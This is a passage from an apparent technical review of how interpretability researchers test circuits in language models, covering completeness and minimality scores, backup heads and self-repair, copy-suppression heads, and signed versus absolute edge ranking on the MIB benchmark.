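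Chen and colleagues changed ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning so that each also starts from a corrupted run and restores clean values. They compared the new versions with the originals on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the new circuits damaged the model more than removing the old ones, and faithfulness was about the same. The greater damage was to be expected. The objective added to Edge Pruning, for instance, favors circuits whose corruption makes the model fail even when everything else is clean, which is the removal test with resample ablation. The similar faithfulness is more informative, since it suggests that a search can recover more of the redundancy without reducing faithfulness or using more edges.

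Readers need to check which test a paper means by "completeness" and whether a high or low value is better. Marks and colleagues want a value near 0. Chen and colleagues measure how much the model's output changes when the circuit is removed, so they want a large value.

Some projects don't need completeness in either sense. Chang and Bergen looked for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to match such predictions with a correlation of 0.959. Removing sets like this badly damaged the models. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that other parameters might be able to make the same predictions, but they needed only one working set as a simple base for studying other circuits.

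### Larger models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) applied the original score to models with 7 billion parameters. The task was to remember what is in which box. After "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and five more such statements, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B and one of 175 heads in FLoat-7B, a version of Llama they had fine-tuned on arithmetic. Both circuits are as accurate as the models they come from.

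Even the smaller circuit has about 5 × 10²¹ subsets, too many to test them all. Prakash and colleagues tested random subsets and the circuit's four groups of heads, but did not run a greedy search. The table shows the accuracy after removing each group.

| Group removed | Llama-7B, full model | Llama-7B, circuit | FLoat-7B, full model | FLoat-7B, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | 82% | 82% |
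| Value Fetcher | 19% | 0% | 51% | 8% |
| Position Transmitter | 23% | 2% | 15% | 11% |
| Position Detector | 4% | 2% | 19% | 7% |
| Structure Reader | 58% | 46% | 68% | 57% |

The easy test was enough to find a serious omission in the FLoat-7B circuit. Without its Value Fetcher heads, which retrieve the name of the object, the circuit is 43 percentage points less accurate than the full model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model has more heads of this kind, or backup heads that become active only when the usual ones are missing.

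The small gaps in the table are harder to interpret. When the Position Detector heads are removed from Llama-7B, the accuracies of 4% and 2% differ by only two points, but both are below the 14% expected from guessing among the seven boxes. If neither the circuit nor the model can do the task, their accuracies will be close no matter what the circuit leaves out, so it is worth reporting both accuracies along with the gap.

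Researchers still use the incompleteness score occasionally. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning changes the IOI circuit, uses it with whole classes of heads as K. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the greedy comparison between circuit and model on a newer language model, so the best-known evidence of what an adversarial search can find still comes from GPT-2 small.

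*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) uses the most similar recent search. At each step, it suppresses the attention head that causes the largest further drop in performance. Because earlier choices stay suppressed, the search can find heads that seem unimportant while their duplicates are working. It stops after ten heads, or when a step adds less than 5% of the first step's effect. The search is designed to discover heads, so it suppresses them only in the full model. A completeness test would also require suppressing the same heads in a proposed circuit at each step and comparing its performance with the full model's.

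## Backup components and self-repair

Searches that ablate one component at a time can overlook redundant components, because each looks irrelevant while another does the same job. Researchers can see that the model depends on them only by ablating them together. If they have no hint about which components to test, they have to try combinations, and even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

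### The IOI backup heads

The best-known example is the Backup Name Mover Heads, which Wang and colleagues found while checking whether they had missed any Name Mover Heads. Knocking out all three known Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Wang and colleagues chose a cutoff of eight, labelling as backups the eight heads that contributed most directly to the answer after the knockout. The label describes their role after the knockout, and in the intact model they behave quite differently from one another. Four closely resemble Name Mover Heads, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

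Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. Studying a model trained without dropout would test this guess.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied such a model, a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts.

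One study compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers that need the missing output.

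Two kinds of response in later layers explain the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The second response came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was ablated.

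In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of the ablated layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs suppressing the logit less, so this figure is little evidence about whether one attention layer replaces another.

A head can have a low ablation score because a later component was cancelling part of its effect, or because a backup takes over when it is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by 0.3. This accurately measures what the head contributes to the final answer, and there is no backup. If a second head instead adds 0.7 only when the first is ablated, the logit also falls by 0.3,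 but the first head was contributing the full 1 in the intact model.

The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so rewards robustness even without dropout, but they didn't test this.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on the kind of text that models train on, using a million tokens for most of their models. They define self-repair as

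self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, though it was usually incomplete. The amount varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

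Some of it occurred in heads with no attention or MLP layer after them. All that remains at that point is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it gets divided by a smaller number, S′, and counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the correct logit for a head in the last layer:

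change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Ablating one head in Pythia-160M shrank the residual stream on most of the tokens where that head mattered most: 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values. Normalisation should matter less for circuit tests that use the logit difference, since the same 2% rescaling adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.56.

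They traced another part of the repair to a few neurons that act like the subtracting MLP in the example above. Llama-7B's final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, and on over 40% of the tokens they examined, the most active of these offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons do this on different prompts, so a researcher can't simply add a fixed set of them to the circuit.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of cancellation is routine. It compares what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If the two outputs are equally long, the second then cancels a fifth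 of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues intervened on a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer would therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, however, so it can't account for the IOI backups.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for circuit research, which only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit. They argue that a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually still stand out even if later layers offset part of their effect. They acknowledge that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts. This is a large exception, because circuit studies nearly always use such sets, and on IOI self-repair made up for almost the entire loss of the Name Mover Heads.

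### Ablating and restoring to identify a gate

Chen and colleagues use their AND, OR and ADDER gates to work out which redundant parts a search will miss. They illustrate the gates with a toy model in which two attention heads feed one later component. Each head outputs 1, or 0 when ablated, and the component receives their sum, x. For AND, the component computes ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. For OR, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). For ADDER, it outputs x, and one of the heads outputs 1.5 instead of 1.

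| Gate | Both heads working | Ablate one head in the intact model | Restore one head after ablating both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | falls to 0 | stays at 0 |
| OR | 1 | stays at 1 | rises to 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | falls to 1 or 1.5 | rises to 1 or 1.5 |

An ablating search can therefore miss inputs to OR gates, and a restoring search can miss inputs to AND gates. Chen and colleagues run both searches and classify an edge as AND if only the ablating search finds it, OR if only the restoring search finds it, and ADDER if both do.

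They checked the classification on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge changed little, but this is weak confirmation because the ablating search had already passed over those edges.

In ACDC runs on IOI, the OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output. Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the difference between runs with different random seeds fell by about 22 edges for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning, compared with the ablating search alone.

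The classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If one search keeps many more than the other, ADDER edges are misclassified as AND or OR. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making the two circuits about the same size. But two circuits of equal size have equal numbers of unshared edges, so the method will find about as many AND edges as OR edges whatever the model contains, and its counts can't show which kind of gate is more common.

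Restoring components also does not reliably find a backup that becomes active only when another component fails. A researcher restores a component by inserting its output from the clean run. If the component was idle in that run, its output doesn't contain the answer, so inserting it doesn't help. The method works for redundant components that are all active at once, like the Induction Heads.

### Pinning the backups

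In a standard example of a backup cause from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

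Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to circuits. They replace the outputs of a set of components, M, with values from an altered prompt, while pinning some later components, W, to their values on the original prompt. The pinned components are called witnesses, and they can't compensate:

effect of M = Y(M original, W original) − Y(M replaced, W original)

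Y is the logit difference on the original prompt, and all other components recompute as usual. In the IOI circuit, pinning reverses the order of the two groups:

| Group | Effect without witnesses | Effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Heads | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Pinning every later component as a witness would leave only the direct effect. The S-Inhibition Heads would then look useless, because they work by changing what the Name Mover Heads attend to. Since researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random choices of witnesses.

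Doing this for every head would be slow on a large model, so their search method, JuntaLearner, patches random sets of heads and learns which heads tend to be in sets with a large effect. The sets start large and shrink during training. A large set can expose redundancy without witnesses because it sometimes contains both a component and its backup.

They also propose two measures for the resulting circuits. "Kill" is the share of the behaviour that disappears when they patch the circuit:

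kill = (score of intact model − score with circuit patched) / (score of intact model − score with all heads patched)

This is 1 minus the removal score that Marks and colleagues use, except that the MLPs stay intact. A circuit can score well on it by breaking something that every task needs, so "net" subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the target task (at most 1) − average kill on the other tasks (each at least 0)

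A circuit's net score is its kill on its own task minus its average kill on the other tasks, so a circuit with a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0 on four others has a net score of 0.8. On Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but had a negative net score on three, where removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target.

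The next table gives average scores over five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores combine results from circuits of different sizes and give more weight to small ones. Matryoshka Attribution is a recent method that learns a ranking by patching everything outside the circuit.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
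| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

(For one-at-a-time patching, EAP and EAP-IG, these are the versions that rank heads by signed effect, so heads that hurt the answer come last.)

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching one head at a time, which redundancy is supposed to make unreliable. The first row looks better partly because Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best of many settings using the same scores it reports. JuntaLearner is clearly faster on Llama, though, taking 14–16 minutes on the slowest task compared with 97 minutes for one-at-a-time patching.

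The table also provides no evidence that pinning witnesses helps, because none of the three single settings pins any. According to a statistical model that Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted to their runs, pinning all eligible witnesses lowered kill, net and faithfulness on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it raised net but lowered the other two. Training on sets of heads that shrink over time, instead of on single heads throughout, improved all three scores in all three language models. Starting with larger sets raised kill and net further but slightly lowered faithfulness.

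Pinning probably lowers kill because it helps to identify the heads that normally perform the task, and removing only those heads in the kill test leaves every backup free to take over.

### Whether an idle component belongs in the circuit

An explanation of why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" can reasonably leave out a head that contributes nothing until a researcher damages the model. Similarly, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, Billy's rock is not the cause, even if it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can produce internal states that no input would produce, and that some self-repair may be accidental. For example, normalisation restores part of a lost logit although it has nothing to do with the task. It is also unclear when to stop adding backup heads to the explanation, since ablating the eight backups as well could activate further heads.

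Wang and colleagues take the wider view that an explanation should include both of two parallel circuits because the model uses both. This argument is convincing when both circuits are active, as in their OR example, but it doesn't settle whether to include a component that is idle on the prompts being studied.

A better argument for including such a component is that it may be inactive only on those prompts. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI backups also move names in more general text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, the backups started moving names on IOI prompts too. They suggest that several heads can do the same task, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal for the others that the task is done. In that case, the backups' inactivity is part of how the model works, and a circuit without them would make wrong predictions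 wherever the first head fails to act. Rushing and Nanda call this hypothesis speculative, and it doesn't seem to fit previous-token and induction heads, which showed no clear self-repair in their informal observations.

McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible, or the parts that compensate for its loss. Niels and Iván's distinction seems enough to answer this question for a true standby component, because such a component is relevant to removing the behaviour but not to explaining how the model normally produces it.

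The IOI backups seem to be active even when the model is undamaged, so they aren't a clean example of this dispute. In the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, patching the backups in an otherwise intact model had an effect of 0.74, or 0.60 with witnesses pinned. If the groups are the same as Wang and colleagues', the 0.60 is about 0.08 for each of the eight backups, compared with 0.39 for each of the three Name Mover Heads. Although each is minor, the backups together have about half the effect of the Name Mover Heads, which is enough to include them even in an account of the undamaged model.

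## Components that push against the right answer

Two of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, make the correct name less likely. A circuit without these Negative Name Mover Heads can do the task better than the full model. Omitting a harmful component can also hide the omission of a helpful one, because the two effects may cancel out and leave the circuit's overall performance equal to the full model's.

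### How the negative heads came to light

Wang and colleagues found heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the first step of their search, when they used path patching on each head's direct route to the final output. Patching the three Name Mover Heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, but patching these two heads caused a large rise, so they must reduce the difference on normal prompts.

Wang and colleagues repeated their copying test with the sign of each head's output reversed, to confirm from the weights that these heads push down the names they attend to. The reversed test measures how often a name is among the five tokens that the head would push down most when attending to it. The rate was 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head.

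Removing both heads, 10.7 and 11.10, from the circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's 3.56. Removing only 11.10 gives 3.13, and removing only 10.7 gives 3.27. The size of each increase is uncertain because the table lists 2.62 for the intact circuit, while the circuit's faithfulness score implies 3.10. From either starting value, removing both heads raises the logit difference by more than the two separate increases combined.

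The training loss makes Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging plausible. Raising the probability of a correct token from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.095, while cutting the probability of the actual next token from 10% to 1% raises it by 2.3. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is right at least 24 times for every mistake. A head that reduces the model's confidence could be useful overall, even if it lowers the score on a task the model nearly always gets right.

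### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found one main function, which works as follows:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. At "and", head 10.7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
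3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The same thing happens on IOI prompts, except that the copied word is correct. The Name Mover Heads promote "Mary", and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and suppress it. Whether 10.7 counts as a negative component therefore depends on the task, since it would help on sentences like the one about love and war.

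The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues tested the head with a query containing only a prediction of one token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head attended more to the predicted token than to any other. They also tested the head's output when it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour the account covers. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the logit of the attended token. They replaced everything else with its mean value.

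effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the full model's output, counting only what the head writes directly to the output. The result was 76.9%, so keeping only copy suppression leaves 23.1% of the divergence that ablating the head would cause. This is unusually good coverage for a test on general text. However, the test keeps the head's real attention strengths, so it doesn't show that anyone could predict how strongly the head will suppress a given word. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain this precisely.

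Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair on IOI. Ablating the Name Mover Heads removes the main source of the "Mary" prediction, so the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the logit difference recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after such an ablation, and attributed 39% of the total recovery to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the Name Mover Heads stop copying it, and they promote that name.

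The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also compensate for each other. When 10.7 suppresses a name, the prediction becomes weaker, so 11.10 suppresses the name less than it would if 10.7 were missing. This is probably why removing both heads from the IOI circuit has such a disproportionate effect.

It is less clear why training produces these heads. One theory is that they hedge the model's predictions. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. A second theory is that the heads correct earlier heads that copy too readily, which could reduce overconfidence as a side effect. A third is that the heads counteract GPT-2's tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because it uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write predictions out. That can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall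 and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

### When omissions cancel

In an invented model, one component adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, so the model scores 3. A circuit with only the first component scores 5, which gives it a recovery score of 5/3 = 167%. A reader who sees a score above 100% at least knows that the circuit is missing something.

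Now suppose the contributions are +3, +2 and −2. The model again scores 3, and so does a circuit that contains only the +3 component. Its recovery score is exactly 100%, although it omits two active components. The completeness test doesn't help either, since it removes only parts of the circuit, and there are just two ways to do that:

| Removed set K | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
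|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 0 |
| the +3 component | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The circuit also passes the removal test, because the model scores 0 without it. A researcher could try every possible K and find nothing wrong.

Scoring each prompt separately can reveal the problem if the cancellation holds only on average. Suppose the three contributions are +3, +3 and −1 on half of the prompts, and +3, +1 and −3 on the other half. The averages are the same as before, but the model scores 5 on the first half and 1 on the second, while the circuit scores 3 on every prompt, so the average absolute gap between them is 2.

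If the two components cancel on every prompt, the researcher has to restore them separately. Adding the +2 component to the circuit raises its score to 5, and adding the −2 component instead lowers it to 1. Either result shows that the complement contains an active component.

Copy suppression makes this slightly harder, because the harmful component may act only in response to the helpful one. Restoring the −2 component by itself then changes nothing, because it has nothing to suppress, but restoring the +2 component still raises the score to 5. Ablating components one at a time in the full model misses the helpful component instead. Removing the +2 component also stops the suppression, so the score stays at 3, whereas removing the suppressor raises it to 5.

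The naive IOI circuit leaves out both the negative heads and all eight backup heads, yet its score is within 0.1 of the model's. Leaving only the negative heads out of the larger circuit raises its score to about 0.5 above the model's. The naive circuit therefore probably comes so close partly because it omits some heads that would raise its score and others that would lower it, and these omissions offset each other.

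### Ranking by signed or absolute effect

Search methods such as EAP and EAP-IG estimate how much each edge raises or lowers the task score. The researcher then has to choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute effect. Ranking by signed effect puts the most helpful edges first and the most harmful last, so small circuits contain no edges with a negative estimated effect. Ranking by absolute effect puts the most influential edges first, whether they raise or lower the score.

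Signed ranking tends to produce circuits that are good at the task, and absolute ranking tends to produce circuits that resemble the model. Neither is guaranteed, as two more additive models show. In each case, the circuit may keep two components:

| Contributions | Full model | Two highest by signed effect | Two highest by absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +1, −3 | 3 | 6 (200%) | 2 (67%) |
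| +2, +2, +2, −3 | 3 | 4 (133%) | −1 (−33%) |

In the first model, absolute ranking comes closer to the full score. In the second model, one component has most of the harmful effect while three share the helpful effect, so absolute ranking includes too much of the harm and gets the wrong answer.

The reverse can happen too. Hanna and Mueller selected features by absolute effect for the garden-path circuit that recovered 348% of the behaviour. They had a good reason to ignore the sign, because both readings of an ambiguous sentence are legitimate. The "negative" features are the ones that favour the garden-path reading, and subtracting the two logits in the other order would make them positive.

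Which ranking is better depends on what the circuit is for. If the goal is to find a small part of the network that can perform the task, components that push against the right answer are unnecessary, and an overshoot is harmless or even welcome. The negative heads are needed to explain why GPT-2 small favors "Mary" by 3.56 rather than 4 or 5, to predict what will happen when part of the model changes, or to explain why the model makes mistakes.

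### What the benchmarks reward

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between two scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, their report on a competition in which teams submitted search methods to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). CPR is the area under the curve of recovery against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. They recommend CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including any undesirable behaviour.

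According to Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the benchmark ranks edges by signed effect when it calculates CPR and by absolute effect when it calculates CMD. The same estimates can therefore yield two different series of circuits. These are the results for EAP and EAP-IG on IOI, with values from altered prompts in place of the removed edges:

| Model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
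|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. The signed EAP-IG circuits for GPT-2 small have a CPR of 1.85, so their recovery is on average at least 0.85 away from 1. The circuits selected by absolute effect are 0.03 away. On Llama, switching from EAP to EAP-IG raises average recovery from slightly below the model's score to about twice the model's score, which is a large improvement as measured by CPR.

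The competition rewarded further overshoot. The best CPR for GPT-2 small on IOI was 2.43, from an entry that averaged the estimates from four search methods. This is progress in finding edges that raise the logit difference, but it isn't evidence that the circuit matches the model more closely.

Nikankin and colleagues' own entry shows that improving one score can worsen the other. They found that 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative estimated effects across ten samples of the training data. Removing edges with uncertain estimates raised CPR on validation data in all six combinations of model and task they tried. But it made CMD worse in four of the six, including Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. The uncertain edges evidently included some that the circuit needed to behave like the model.

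They also tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive estimates and filling the rest by absolute effect, to keep absolute ranking from selecting too many harmful edges. This reduced CMD for GPT-2 small on IOI from 0.041 to 0.022, but it helped in only three of the six combinations, even though they chose the share separately for each. On the public test data, where they combined it with a different selection algorithm, it helped in four of six, by less than 0.003 each time. The right balance of helpful and harmful edges seems to vary too much between tasks for a simple rule to work well.

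In their comparison of search methods, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both ways. These are the average faithfulness scores over their three models and five tasks:

| Method | Signed effect | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Signed ranking scores higher in every comparison, but the score caps recovery at 100%. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference therefore gets a perfect score, while one that includes a negative head and falls slightly short of 100% scores lower. The table is good evidence that signed ranking finds small circuits that can do the task, but it gives little evidence about which ranking better matches the model.

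In their results on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than their own method, JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits overshot. Matryoshka Attribution's average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, tried to take harmful effects into account by changing the score. They looked for circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that are associated with how useful a science question is for training. Since such circuits might contain components that help and components that harm, they used an absolute-value version of CPR:

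Abs-CPR = |T(circuit) − T(corrupted)| / |T(full model) − T(corrupted)|

T is the margin by which the model favors the correct answer, and the corrupted run adds random noise to the input. The circuits scored much higher than random sets of edges of the same size, which suggests they contain edges that strongly influence the margin.

However, taking the absolute value of the total is different from ranking components by absolute effect. If the corrupted run scores 0 and the full model 3, a circuit that scores −3 gets 100%, although it favors the wrong answer as strongly as the model favors the right one. A circuit that scores 6 gets 200%. Components whose effects cancel within the circuit add nothing to the score, so it doesn't measure their total influence either. To check whether a circuit with harmful components matches the model, researchers need the difference |T(circuit) − T(full model)|,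 which is 6 for the circuit that scores −3 and 3 for the circuit that scores 6.

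## Testing whether every component is needed

Researchers can test whether a circuit needs a component by removing it and checking whether the score changes, but this test fails when the circuit contains backup components. In Wang and colleagues' OR model, for example, a complete explanation includes two parallel circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can give the answer without the other. Removing a node from one of them therefore doesn't change the score, so every node in the correct explanation looks unnecessary.

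### The minimality score

Wang and colleagues get around this by removing other components first. For a node v in the circuit C, and a set K of other nodes in C, they calculate

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

This is the change in the circuit's score when v goes, given that K has already gone. A circuit is minimal if every v has at least one K that makes the change large. (The formula in the running text of the paper's first version is different, but this one, from a figure caption, matches the scores they report.)

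In the toy model, suppose v is a node in C₁ and K is all of C₂. Without K, the circuit still scores 1, because C₁ works. Removing v as well breaks C₁, and the score falls to 0. The same argument works for the nodes of C₂, so the combined circuit passes. Removing a node that does nothing would not change the score for any K, so that node would fail.

The minimality test keeps everything outside C ablated, so it shows whether the circuit needs v, not whether the full model does. In Niels and Iván's backup example, the circuit {A, B₂} passes the test with K empty because removing B₂ halves its score. B₂ is only a backup and does nothing in the intact model, but it looks essential here because the circuit leaves out B₁.

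### The IOI heads

For most of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues built K from the head's own class. For others they made what they call a more careful choice. These are some of the results, with the score as a percentage of the full model's logit difference of 3.56:

| Head | Class | K | F without K | F without K and the head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate Token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
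| 5.9 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | none | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 11.9 | Backup Name Mover | all name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head scores at least 1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that they didn't interpret irrelevant nodes, though they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

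For the weakest heads, this conclusion rests on very small differences. Heads 11.9 and 9.0 each change the logit difference by 0.04, which alters the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 4%. Wang and colleagues measured even these small effects only after removing what appear to be twelve other heads, which left the circuit with an eighth of the model's logit difference. They give no error bars, and their two figures for the intact circuit, 2.62 and 3.10, differ by 0.48, twelve times the effect of either head. They also set no threshold for a "large" score. A better standard would be the effect of removing components known to be irrelevant, and a later significance test for edges uses roughly this idea.

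Head 9.6 passes the minimality test because the formula takes the absolute value of the change in score. Removing this head raises the score, although it is a Name Mover Head and its removal should lower the score. Perhaps the negative heads suppress "Mary" less once the last Name Mover Head is gone, while the backup heads promote it more. Removing 9.6 might lower the score with a different K, but Wang and colleagues list only one K for each head.

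The scores also don't rank the heads by importance. Head 0.10, one of the "fuzzy" heads, scores 30%, three times as much as head 9.9. But Wang and colleagues tested 0.10 after removing the rest of its class, and 9.9 with every other head in place. They removed nine of the name-moving heads one at a time, so the K for each head consists of the heads removed before it. The nine removals lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 0.81, and a different order would have divided that loss differently among the heads.

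### Choosing K

A head in this circuit has 2²⁵ possible sets K, or about 34 million, and it passes the minimality test if any one of them gives a large enough score. A single bad K is enough to fail the completeness test, so a more thorough search makes completeness harder to pass and minimality easier. If the scores are noisy, the largest of many thousands could be sizeable even for a component that does nothing. A component that fails after a long search is a good candidate for removal, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the component is needed, unless the researcher fixed K in advance or confirmed the effect on new prompts.

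The Induction Heads show how freely K can be chosen. For 5.5 and 6.9, K is the other Induction Heads. For 5.8 and 5.9, K is the two negative heads. Removing those raises the circuit's score to 4.07, so the score can drop further when the head being tested is removed. Wang and colleagues don't report the drop for 5.8 and 5.9 under the usual choice of K, but it was presumably smaller.

Prakash and colleagues chose K by a fixed procedure when they pruned their circuit for remembering what is in which box. They couldn't use whole classes, because removing all the other Value Fetcher heads does so much damage that no single head can repair it. For each head v, they ranked the other heads in its group by how much v matters when that head is missing, and put up to the top 30% into K. They then kept v only if it passed this test:

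[F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))] / F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) ≥ 1%

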